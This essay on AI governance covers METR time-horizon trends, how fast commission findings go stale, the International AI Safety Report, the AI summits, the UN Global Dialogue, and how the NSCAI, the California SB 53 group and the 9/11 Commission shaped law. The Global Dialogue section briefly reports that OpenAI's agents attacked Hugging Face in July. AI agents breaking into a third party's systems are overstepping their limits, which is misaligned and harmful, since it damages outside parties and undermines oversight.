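A programme can combine these methods. In 2020 the genome ethics programme spent 68 percent of its $22 million on projects researchers proposed and 32 percent on projects its own staff initiated. An AI programme with a similar split could let most scholars pursue problems officials haven't noticed, and use the remaining money to commission work a named regulator has asked for, such as a study of how often human reviewers catch an AI agent's mistakes after the reviewers' first month on the job.

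## Standing conferences, temporary commissions and the speed of AI

A study of how many mistakes human reviewers catch might take a year to plan, run and publish, and by then companies would be using different AI agents. Commissions and conferences have the same problem. How much it matters depends on how fast AI improves, how long the members take to reach their conclusions, and whether those conclusions rest on what AI could do when they studied it.

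### The pace in numbers

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of AI's pace. It gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It then fits a curve relating task length to an agent's chance of completing the task. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

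The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so researchers describe its growth by doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In November it published results from a new set of tasks, some much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's figures from that update, which put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the best models' horizon at about one working week.

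If the horizon doubles every *D* months and a body works for *T* months, the horizon grows in that time by a factor of

2^(*T*/*D*).

The table applies this to three working lives, using METR's fastest and slowest January estimates, the November figure, and the round figure of four months that press accounts often use.

| Working life | 89 days | 3.6 months | 4 months | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
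| 120 days (the Super Intelligence Force's first task) | 2.5 times | 2.1 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Six months (Baird's first report) | 4.1 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| Two years (roughly the life of Lieu's proposed commission) | 300 times | 100 times | 64 times | 13 times |

The choice of doubling time makes little difference for a 120-day body, but over a two-year commission it changes the projected growth from 13-fold to 300-fold. The founders of such a commission therefore can't know even roughly what kind of AI will exist when its members report.

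The rate may also change while they work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it called proprietary. If the doubling time did fall from four months to two halfway through a two-year commission, the horizon would double three times in the first year and six times in the second, and would end up 512 times as long.

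These figures do not mean that AI becomes 64 or 512 times as dangerous or useful. Unlike most jobs, METR's January tasks were self-contained and had answers that a computer could check. METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Its figure for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model, was 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729. It warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. METR researcher David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI. The November tasks extend the measurable range, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe these abilities as getting harder to measure.

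Progress on real work looks slower than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that agents inside those companies complete 80 percent of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, less than a thirtieth of what the benchmark trend implies, and found that the gap was widening. But according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. A commission that took evidence in March and reported in October would have described agents half as likely to succeed on these tasks as those in use when it reported.

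AI's abilities also improve at different rates. METR asked AI models to design new tests for its researchers, who found none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A panel that studies AI's judgement may therefore have more time than one that studies its ability to program.

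### Which findings go stale

Suppose a finding holds until the time horizon has grown by a factor of *k*. It then lasts for

*D* × log₂ *k*

months after the members gather their evidence. With a doubling time of four months, a finding that can survive a tenfold increase lasts about 13 months. A commission that gathers evidence at the start and reports after six months leaves officials about seven months to use it. One that takes two years publishes the finding almost 11 months after it stopped being true.

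Measurements of what AI can do go out of date fastest. In February 2026, the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) stated that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Naam puts the tasks that model can complete with an 80 percent success rate at four hours of human work. If "reliably" means about 80 percent, the half-hour figure was too low by a factor of eight within about three months, partly because evidence collection had to stop some time before publication.

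Arguments about responsibility can stay relevant much longer. Whether a company should pay when its agent exceeds its instructions is much the same question for a one-hour task as for a one-week task. A patient who never learned that a hospital was giving her records to an AI company didn't consent, however good the company's model is. Germany's ban on choosing crash victims by age doesn't depend on how well a car can guess someone's age.

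A principle can depend on an unstated factual assumption. "A person must approve every action" sounds permanent, but it works only if reviewers can keep up and still notice mistakes. Members can state such a condition in the principle, for example that human approval is an adequate safeguard only while reviewers catch at least half of harmful actions. Officials would then know what to measure and when to reopen the question. Some developers already make "if-then" commitments of this kind, promising particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular ability.

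### The International AI Safety Report

The most developed attempt to keep a scientific assessment current is the International AI Safety Report. Governments asked for it in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Bengio writes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the project. Governments have much less control over his report than over the IPCC's assessments, whose summaries for policymakers they approve line by line. More than eight years passed between the final volumes of the IPCC's last two full assessments.

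Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio chooses the scope and the writers and makes the final decisions on the text. An advisory panel nominated by the EU, the UN, the OECD and the 30 countries invited to Bletchley comments on drafts. If its members can't agree, Bengio decides, and those who still object may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The writers are not allowed to recommend policies. They may cite good research that hasn't yet been through peer review, which can take longer than the time horizon takes to double.

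This arrangement is fast because no government can delay the text. But readers have to trust one man, who has strong public views on AI's dangers and now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. His mistakes could affect both main international assessments, and readers who saw the two agree might take that as independent confirmation.

Even so, after an interim version in May 2024, Bengio's team published its first full report slightly late, in January 2025 instead of the last quarter of 2024 as planned. The team then decided that a yearly report was too slow on its own, so in October and November 2025 it issued two short "key updates", one on AI's capabilities and what they meant for risk, and one on technical safeguards and risk management.

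The second full edition followed in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote it, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The government nominees and a group of senior researchers then commented on a combined version, as did civil-society organisations and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers decided which comments to accept.

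Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the subject to risks from the most capable systems. They dropped the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. They added scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. These help keep the report from going stale because readers can see where the writers expected AI to go next as well as where it was.

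A small calculation shows how much the short updates can help. If writers need *w* months after they stop gathering evidence, and a new report appears every *p* months, the evidence in the latest report is on average

*w* + *p*/2

months old. Suppose a yearly report takes three months to write. Its evidence is nine months old on average, long enough for the time horizon to grow almost fivefold at one doubling every four months. An update every four months that takes one month to write brings the average age down to three months, and the growth to about 1.7 times. More frequent updates would leave less time for review, so they suit test results better than contested judgements about society.

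The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had proposed a similar split, in which the UN would run a broad process lasting several years while a separate group led by independent scientists published a yearly assessment of the risks of advanced AI. The two bodies now divide the subjects roughly that way, but the UN panel also publishes every year and has begun to issue briefs on single topics. Its findings on the Hugging Face break-in appeared ten weeks after the attack. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested publishing even more often, with reports from each working group every six months and special reports on urgent subjects.

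The International AI Safety Report still has no permanent host. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide its secretariat until participating countries agree on one. For the 2026 edition, the UK's AI Security Institute shared the job with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. A change in the UK government's priorities could therefore disrupt a report that more than 30 countries and organisations help to prepare.

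### The Macy conferences

People have to meet many times before they can discuss some questions properly. The Macy conferences on cybernetics are the classic example. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, an American medical charity, paid for ten meetings between March 1946 and April 1953. Most lasted two days, so the series amounted to about three weeks of conversation over seven years.

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired a core group of about 20 people and invited a few guests to each meeting. The mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann attended alongside the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, as well as psychologists, physiologists, a philosopher and an ecologist. Speakers gave short, informal talks and expected interruptions. Because the same people came back, a psychologist who misunderstood a circuit at one meeting could ask about it again at the next.

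The group's main achievement was a shared vocabulary. Engineers had used "feedback" to describe how a machine, such as a thermostat, uses the results of its actions to correct itself. The members applied the word to a hand reaching for a glass, an animal population and a quarrel between social groups, which let people from different fields see that they were studying similar processes. In his summary of the first nine meetings, McCulloch wrote that members had learned to know one another better and "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves", but he did not claim much agreement on substance.

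Shared words can also hide disagreement. In 1950 the physiologist Ralph Gerard complained that members had begun by using the digital computer as an analogy for the brain and had slipped into talking as though the brain really was one. Steve Heims's history, *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), shows that the social scientists had trouble turning the new ideas into reliable findings about society. Wiener and von Neumann, the group's most famous members, had both left by the last meeting.

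A Macy-style conference on AI would suit questions such as what "control" of an AI agent means to an engineer, a judge and a general. It wouldn't be useful for comparing models, because seven years of meetings would span about 21 doublings at the current pace. The Macy group also didn't have to advise anyone. Its funder, a private foundation, wanted better communication among scientists, which is easier to provide than a recommendation by a set date.

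### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international AI summits recur, but their subject has drifted because each host chooses the agenda and the guests, and no permanent secretariat carries unfinished work from one summit to the next.

| Summit | Official name | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Severe risks from the most advanced systems |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, with innovation and inclusion added |
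| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Investment, public-interest uses and sustainability |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Development and access, with safe and trusted AI one of seven themes |

Britain started the series of summits at Bletchley, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks of AI. In Paris 15 months later, the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement.

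People who worry mainly about catastrophe see this drift as a failure, but it also reflects who attended. A country with few data centres may care more about getting access to AI than about losing control of systems it doesn't have. In his foreword to the 2026 safety report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied safety to inclusion and asked for fair access to computing power and data. An agenda that ignored those concerns would probably have attracted fewer governments. However, agents became much more capable between the first summit and the fourth, while the summits devoted a smaller part of their programme to the risk that Bletchley's hosts considered most urgent.

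The summits worked best when one set a deadline for the next. In Seoul, 16 companies promised that by the Paris summit they would publish plans for managing severe risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025. The companies wrote the plans themselves and most had no legal duty to follow them, but the deadline let outsiders check whether they had published them. The safety report has also benefited from having summits as deadlines, since its full editions came out just before the Paris and New Delhi summits.

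### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a firmer schedule. The General Assembly decided that the Dialogue would meet once a year for up to two days alongside other UN events, first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. Every member state can take part, as can companies, scientists and civil-society groups. The co-chairs write a summary, so governments don't have to negotiate a text.

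The Dialogue also gives the UN's scientific panel a fixed audience, because the panel must present its annual report there, according to UN News' *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. More than 30 of the panel's 40 members planned to be in Geneva for the first meeting, on July 6 and 7. This gave officials a good chance to question the scientists, but the panel had released its report only on July 1, which left small delegations five days to read it and get instructions from their capitals.

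A two-day meeting of this size leaves little time for conversation. If each of the UN's 193 members spoke for three minutes, the speeches would take almost ten hours. Smaller sessions can help, but diplomats usually speak for their governments and can't change their minds during a discussion the way a Macy participant could.

The yearly schedule also soon proved too slow. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, less than a week after the delegates finished. The General Assembly and the Security Council could still discuss the attack, but the Dialogue, the forum created for AI, had no regular meeting until 2027. Its founders could fix this by letting the co-chairs call a short online meeting after a serious incident.

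### What permanence adds

A permanent body can correct itself. After journalists found errors in the IPCC's fourth assessment, including a false claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, the organisation requested an independent review. It then changed how it prepares reports, describes uncertainty and handles errors, according to an IPCC account of its principles. Once a temporary commission has closed, it has no staff to correct a similar mistake and no later edition in which to publish the correction.

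A standing conference also gives rivals time to learn whom they can trust, which is one reason the Pugwash scientists kept meeting through the Cold War. In an emergency, an official who has argued with a foreign counterpart for five years may be able to phone that person and get an honest answer. A new commission can't provide such relationships, however expert its members.

The main drawback of a standing body is routine. It has to fill its next report even when little has happened, and members who have spent years describing the problem one way may be slow to accept another description. Its staff also have jobs to protect, so they may find new reasons to keep it going and, like members of a commission seeking renewal, avoid offending the governments that decide its future.

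Governments can make some parts of a body permanent and others temporary. A small standing staff could keep the records and rerun the tests, while commissions with fixed end dates work on liability or consent. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model on its tasks, so staff with similar methods could start new tests a month before a commission finished. The members would then have to revise only the conclusions whose stated conditions no longer held.

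## How reports become policy, and how often

Even an accurate, up-to-date report changes nothing unless somebody with power acts on it. In FDD's *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023), the transcript of an event in Washington, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt recalled asking a friend who had written a doctoral thesis on commissions how they go wrong. The friend told him that most fail because people admire the report "and then nothing happens".

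### What counts as influence

Commissions often measure their success by counting the recommendations that became law. Some of those laws were probably coming anyway. If *e* is the share of recommendations that a legislature enacts, and *b* is the share it would have enacted without the report, the commission's influence is

*e* − *b*.

A commission can raise its success rate by recommending what legislators already plan to do. Suppose one commission makes 100 recommendations and Congress enacts 60, but 50 of those were already in bills that had enough votes. Another makes ten and Congress enacts four, none of which would have passed otherwise. The first has the higher success rate, at 60 percent against 40, but only 10 percent of its recommendations made a difference, compared with 40 percent of the second's.

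Nobody can observe *b* directly, so researchers look for indirect evidence of influence. If a law repeats a distinctive sentence from a report, its drafters probably copied it, unless both documents took it from an older bill. Dated drafts of a bill can show whether a provision appeared before or after the report. Legislators can also explain where they got an idea, although they have a reason to credit a respected panel for something they already wanted. The EU's AI Act provides unusually clear evidence because its preamble names the expert group whose principles it uses. A commission's own count is much weaker evidence.

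Opinions differ on how often commissions succeed. Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, said at the same Washington event that scholars usually find that politicians use commissions to pretend they have acted. He named the 9/11 Commission and Schmidt's AI commission as exceptions. Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) assesses national security commissions more favorably, particularly those created after a crisis. AI bodies are too few and too recent for a reliable success rate, so the histories of individual bodies are the best evidence available.

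### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in a defence act that President Trump signed on August 13, 2018. Congress wanted findings within six months, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New “Commission on AI”* (2018), but the final report came out in March 2021. Six congressional committees chose 12 of the commission's 15 members, with one pick each for the chair and the senior minority-party member. The defense secretary chose two and the commerce secretary one. Both Armed Services Committees had picks, so the legislators who write the annual defence bill had a stake in the commission from the start.

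Schmidt chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. The other members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as scientists, investors and former officials.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence sent Congress recommendations every few months instead of saving them for the end. Its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) contains 66 of them and an appendix of legislative language. Schmidt said the plan was to work through the annual defence bill and write the legislation for Congress, which he admitted was "pretty arrogant". In their *Joint Written Testimony* (2021), Schmidt, Work and colleagues said they had also drafted executive orders for the president and would spend the commission's remaining months getting the recommendations carried out.

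The defence bill was a good choice because, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, it is one of the few bills that Congress treats as essential every year. Kraus (2026) finds in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has passed as part of it.

Several counts of the commission's success are in circulation:

| Count | Who gave it | What it covers |
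|---|---|---|
| 19 recommendations | Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson | The defence act for fiscal 2021 |
| More than 190 laws | The Batch, an AI newsletter, citing *Wired* | Laws of 2021 that contain the commission's recommendations |
| 54 pieces of legislation | The journalist Katrina Northrop, who names no source | Text the commission wrote that had become law by June 2022 |
| About two-thirds | Schmidt | The share of the commission's draft legislation that reached the defence acts by 2023 |

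Rigler's number and the figure of 190 both appear in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). The figure of 190 can't be right as it stands, because Congress passed fewer than 190 laws in all of 2021. It may refer to separate provisions or to bills that had only been introduced. The other counts could be true, since they measure different things, but the two with a named source come from the commission's own people. None of the counts excludes what Congress would have passed anyway.

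The share of recommendations that Congress enacted also can't be calculated by dividing 19 by 66 (29 percent), because many of the 19 must have come from earlier batches. The House and Senate had each passed a version of the 2021 defence bill by the end of July 2020, and the 66 recommendations came out in October.

One of the earlier recommendations shows that a proposal can be "enacted" without requiring anyone to act. In 2020 the commission proposed a steering committee on emerging technology, led by the deputy defense secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a senior intelligence official. The 2021 act includes a section on a steering committee on the same subject, so the commission very likely influenced it. But according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*, the act only permits the defense secretary to set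 one up. Congress did not order the Pentagon to form an AI steering committee until the act for fiscal 2026, which put the deputy secretary and the vice chairman in charge. The commission's proposal could have influenced that decision, or Congress may simply have chosen the two obvious officials.

Other ideas came from several sources. The commission proposed a pilot of a national AI research resource early in 2020, and Congress used the 2021 act to set up a task force to design one. At about the same time, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy of Stanford University were campaigning for a national research cloud, much the same idea.

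A recommendation can also be repeated in a later report without being funded. The commission recommended that the government spend $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research by 2026. The Senate's 2024 roadmap endorsed that figure and credited the commission, but Congress never provided the money.

The best testimony from a legislator is a press release in which Senator Michael Bennet said his amendments to a 2021 Senate bill on competition with China "draw on recommendations" from the commission. *Working the Refs* reports the statement, and its publisher, the Tech Transparency Project, is a critic of Schmidt with no reason to flatter him. Schmidt told Nikkei Asia that the commission "played a big role" in getting the bill through the Senate, but Bennet's statement is more useful because he identified particular amendments and could have taken the credit himself.

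### The criticism of its industry members

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued the commission for its records and for access to its meetings. EPIC says that none of the commission's full or working-group meetings were open to the public in the first year. A federal judge ruled in 2020 that the commission had to follow the open-meetings law. In 2021, the commissioners testified to Congress that they had worked "in a transparent manner" for two years, a description that fits the second year much better than the first.

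EPIC's other complaint was about Schmidt's financial interests. His disclosure of them when he joined the commission ran to 38 pages, and the government withheld every page from the public, according to EPIC's *Playing Both Sides AI Policy*. The Denver Gazette, citing a CNBC investigation, reported that he also invested in an AI company while he was chairman, but it found no evidence that he broke ethics rules. Walter Shaub, an ethics specialist, said the arrangement was legal but "not the right thing to do".

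In Northrop's *The Bridge Builder* (2022), John Davisson of EPIC complained that industry had been "steering the ship". Schmidt's spokesperson replied that Schmidt had served presidents of both parties and that his charitable work met all legal and ethical requirements. Northrop also notes that Congress did not mention China when it set up the commission, but the commission's final report mentions China more than 600 times.

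Four commissioners worked for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which sell the cloud computing that a national research resource would need to buy. Nothing suggests that these members supported the idea for that reason, and many academics wanted it too. Still, the commission's success makes the conflict of interest more important, because a biased panel can do much more harm when it writes the text of laws than when it is ignored.

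### California: from a veto to SB 53

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener to regulate the most powerful AI models. Newsom complained that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models and lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. CalMatters (2025) reports that he formed a group of academic experts at the same time. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

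The group released a draft in March 2025 and its final report on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) sets out eight principles and does not argue for or against any bill. Three are too general to trace into a law: legislators should balance benefits against risks, use many kinds of evidence, and remember that early choices are hard to undo. The other five cover company transparency (two principles), whistleblowers and outside evaluation, incident reporting, and the thresholds that decide which companies a law applies to.

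Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in early 2025, originally to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. On July 8, three weeks after the final report, he amended it to cover company safety plans and incident reports. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) shows that on July 16 the bill's official title still mentioned only CalCompute, foundation models and whistleblowers. The committee then proposed further changes to adopt more of the group's advice, including yearly outside audits from 2030.

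By September, the bill no longer included the audits. In a second analysis, dated September 11, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than ten ways legislators had narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents.

| The group's advice | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025, with the committee's changes | SB 53 in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish how they manage risks | Yes, with redactions | Large developers publish safety plans and a report on each model | Kept, with lighter duties for companies whose revenue is $500 million or less |
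| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Outside evaluation | Independent audits | Independent audits from 2030 | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Incident reporting | Developers report | Developers must report; the public may | Kept, but some incidents count only if they injure or kill someone |
| Thresholds that can change | A state board updates them | The attorney general updates the definition of a large developer | A state department suggests changes to the Legislature |

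All five measures in the table have a precedent in the bill that Newsom vetoed, so the group can't claim to have invented them, but it may have helped decide which of that bill's measures survived. The dates suggest that its report prompted the July amendments, and the reporting system closely follows its advice to combine compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from other people. On a generous count, the group had five successes out of five, though a strict count would exclude outside evaluation because nobody has to commission an audit. The committee described the bill in one place as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations, and in another as incorporating "some" of them.

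The law may reflect companies' existing practice rather than the group's report. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* credits the group but also says the bill turns developers' voluntary commitments into law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says developers meet the transparency duty if they already publish the required information in the documents they release with each model. Legislators might have agreed on such a modest requirement without any report.

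Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. He had objected to SB 1047 partly because it covered only the biggest models, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. SB 53 instead lightened the burden on developers. SB 1047 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and required developers to maintain a way to shut their models down, while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. The lighter burden probably did more to win Newsom's signature than any new evidence. The report still gave him a respectable reason to sign a successor to a bill he had rejected, and Wiener had good reason to remind him that his own experts had written it.

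### The Senate's forums and roadmap

Senators Chuck Schumer, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young held nine AI Insight Forums with more than 150 experts between September and December 2023. The first, on September 13, drew the most attention. Its 22 guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Bill Gates, and union and civil-rights leaders. More than 60 senators attended, but they had to submit their questions in writing. The forums were closed to the public. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the secrecy, and Senator Josh Hawley stayed away.

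The four hosts published their roadmap in May 2024 and left the committees to write the bills. The Rules Committee approved three bills on AI and elections that same day, and in July the Commerce Committee approved one that would have given the federal AI testing institute a basis in law, but Congress enacted none of these four bills.

The enacted law with the strongest link to the roadmap is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and the roadmap had supported legislation on that subject. But the act would probably have passed without the forums. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who were not among the four hosts, wrote the bill, victims and the First Lady campaigned for it, and many states had already passed similar laws.

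The forums may also have influenced policy in a less obvious way, through Rounds. The roadmap asked committees to define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely it was and work out a policy for it. A year later, Rounds proposed a Pentagon committee on the subject, which Congress created through the defence bill in December 2025. He may have picked up the idea at the forums, though the sequence of events is the only evidence for this. If he did, the committee is the forums' most concrete result, and it took two years.

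### The UN advisory body and the scientific panel

Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its interim report that December listed regular scientific assessment among the jobs an international system should do. The final report, published on September 19, 2024, made seven recommendations, starting with an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue between governments.

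Three days later, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, which promised both. The final report can't have been the source, because the Compact's first draft, from April 2024, already contained a scientific panel and a dialogue. The interim report might have been, or the idea may have come from the secretary-general's technology envoy, who sat on the advisory body and whose office also supported the negotiations.

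Governments then had to agree on the panel's design. The Compact called for the president of the General Assembly to appoint two countries to lead the talks. Costa Rica and Spain led them, and the assembly adopted the founding resolution in August 2025. The panel's members were appointed 28 months after the advisory body was created, enough time for AI agents' time horizon to double about seven times if it doubles every four months.

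States were selective about the rest. The advisory body wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year, but states agreed to one meeting. The global fund for AI that the body recommended is still a proposal. The UN turned the envoy's office into an office for digital technology in general instead of creating the AI office the body had suggested. The panel and the dialogue were the easiest recommendations to accept, because neither has authority over governments and the panel relies partly on voluntary contributions.

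### Baird's claim about the 9/11 Commission

Baird treats the 9/11 Commission as proof that a commission can produce law quickly, and the dates support her. Congress created it in November 2002, and it reported on July 22, 2004. President Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act less than five months later, on December 17. The act created a director of national intelligence, as the commission had recommended, and required a system for agencies to share information about terrorism.

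She is also right that the commission drew on the work of her Markle task force. The commission praised the task force by name in its report for designing a trusted network for sharing information. Philip Zelikow, who ran the commission's staff, had been the task force's executive director, and Slade Gorton, a former senator, was a member of both bodies.

Baird's statement that agencies had begun to carry out the Markle plan is more doubtful. The commissioners wrote in July 2004 that government had widely discussed the plan but that it "has not yet been converted into action". Some agencies may still have started on parts of it.

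She doesn't mention how much the members did after they reported. The commission's mandate expired in August 2004, so its ten members raised private money and continued as the 9/11 Public Discourse Project. They gave speeches, testified and pressed Congress to act before the end of the year. Victims' families lobbied alongside them during a presidential election campaign. Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman turned the recommendations into a bill.

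In December 2005 the former 9/11 commissioners graded the government on all 41 of their recommendations, giving one A-minus, 12 Ds and five Fs. Information sharing, the subject of the Markle plan, got a D a year after the plan became law. When Democrats took over the House in January 2007, their first bill was meant to carry out the unfinished recommendations, and Bush signed a second act that August.

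Other commissions have had similar trouble after lawmakers adopted their recommendations. Gallagher co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to study cyber defence. At its urging, Congress required a national cyber exercise and a plan to keep the economy running after an attack. By 2023, he said, neither had happened "in a meaningful sense". An AI commission that disbanded after publishing its report might never learn whether anyone carried out the laws that came from it.

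### What carried the reports into policy

A recommendation benefits a great deal from a legislator who will spend time on it. The Solarium commission had four sitting members of Congress, including Jim Langevin, who chaired the House subcommittee for cyber policy. Gallagher recalled that Langevin pursued him constantly on the House floor about letters and people he needed to talk to. But a powerful sponsor is evidently not enough. Schumer, the majority leader, was a host of the Senate forums, but he and his colleagues had no finished bill to put to a vote.

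Ready-made text spares busy congressional staff the weeks of work that a vague recommendation gives them. The panel doesn't have to write the text itself. California's experts wrote none, but Wiener already had a bill he could amend. When a panel does draft laws, its members' interests can influence the wording, so legislators should publish who wrote each provision and have their own lawyers check it. For the AI commission, an outsider could compare the published drafts with the defence acts line by line. This would measure the commission's influence better than any of the existing counts.

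Reports are also more likely to become policy when they arrive shortly before a deadline for a decision. The annual defence bill, the end of California's legislative session and the UN's September 2024 summit all provided such deadlines. The most powerful version is the American procedure for closing military bases. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list of closures. Once the president approved the list, it took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 days, which Congress never did. Few legislators would give a panel on AI that much power, but they could guarantee its proposals a vote by a set date.

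A duty to respond is a milder requirement. The government can still reject a recommendation, but it has to give a reason, which critics can then dispute. Britain's government is expected to answer reports from parliamentary committees within two months. Without such a rule, a report may get no follow-up. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, found in 2017 that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 public inquiries held since 1990. In the United States, Congress created something close to a duty to respond after the American AI commission had finished. The defence act for fiscal 2022 called for reports and briefings on the commission's recommendations, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary AI Provisions National Defense Authorization Act 2022*.

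Finally, people can carry a report's ideas into their next jobs. Schmidt called former staff "your emissaries" and compared them to someone a company places inside a customer it hopes to sell to. Mark Montgomery, who ran the Solarium staff, estimated that 23 of its roughly 25 long-term members went into government. Former staff know why a recommendation exists and can explain it when a new official wants to drop it. But they may also keep promoting an idea after the evidence has changed.

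Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the AI commission's team continued as a private body, the Special Competitive Studies Project, funded by a nonprofit run by Schmidt's family. Ylli Bajraktari, who led the staff of both, said in 2023 that congressional offices still came to him about recommendations that had not passed. This continuity was useful, but Congress no longer chose the members or the questions. A public body that wants its work to last could avoid this loss of control by keeping two or three staff on the public payroll for a few years after it reports.

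| Body | Sponsor with a vote | Ready-made text | Deadline tied to a decision | Duty to respond | People who stayed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | Yes, on the committees that chose members | Yes | Yes, the yearly defence bill | Partly, added afterwards | Yes |
| California working group | Yes, Wiener | No, but a bill existed | Yes, the end of the session | No | No clear evidence |
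| Senate forums | Yes, the four hosts | No | No | No | Yes, as senators |
| UN advisory body | Partly, through states negotiating the Compact | Partly, in the interim report | Yes, the 2024 summit | No | Yes, in the envoy's office |
| 9/11 Commission | Yes, McCain and Lieberman | No, the senators wrote it | Partly, an election and the end of the session | No | Yes, with private money |

The forums produced the least and are the only body in the table without a deadline, but the table is too small and selective to show that deadlines matter. It covers four AI bodies and one older commission, which are included because people still write about them, whereas forgotten panels leave little to study. Even if every entry were a plain yes or no, the five mechanisms could combine in 32 ways, so five cases can't show which mechanisms matter.

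The causation may also run the other way, because legislators who already agree on a subject are more likely to sponsor a report, set a date for a vote and ask for draft text. The AI commission mostly asked Congress to spend money and compete with China, which both parties liked, while the forums had to deal with regulation, on which the parties disagreed. Swapping the two bodies' methods might have changed the results very little.

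A convener could, at almost no cost, make it easier to judge whether the next panel influenced legislation. On the day the panel first meets, a legislature's research service could publish a list of every pending bill on the panel's subject and how much support each one has. If the panel later claimed credit for a law, anyone could check whether the idea was already on the list.
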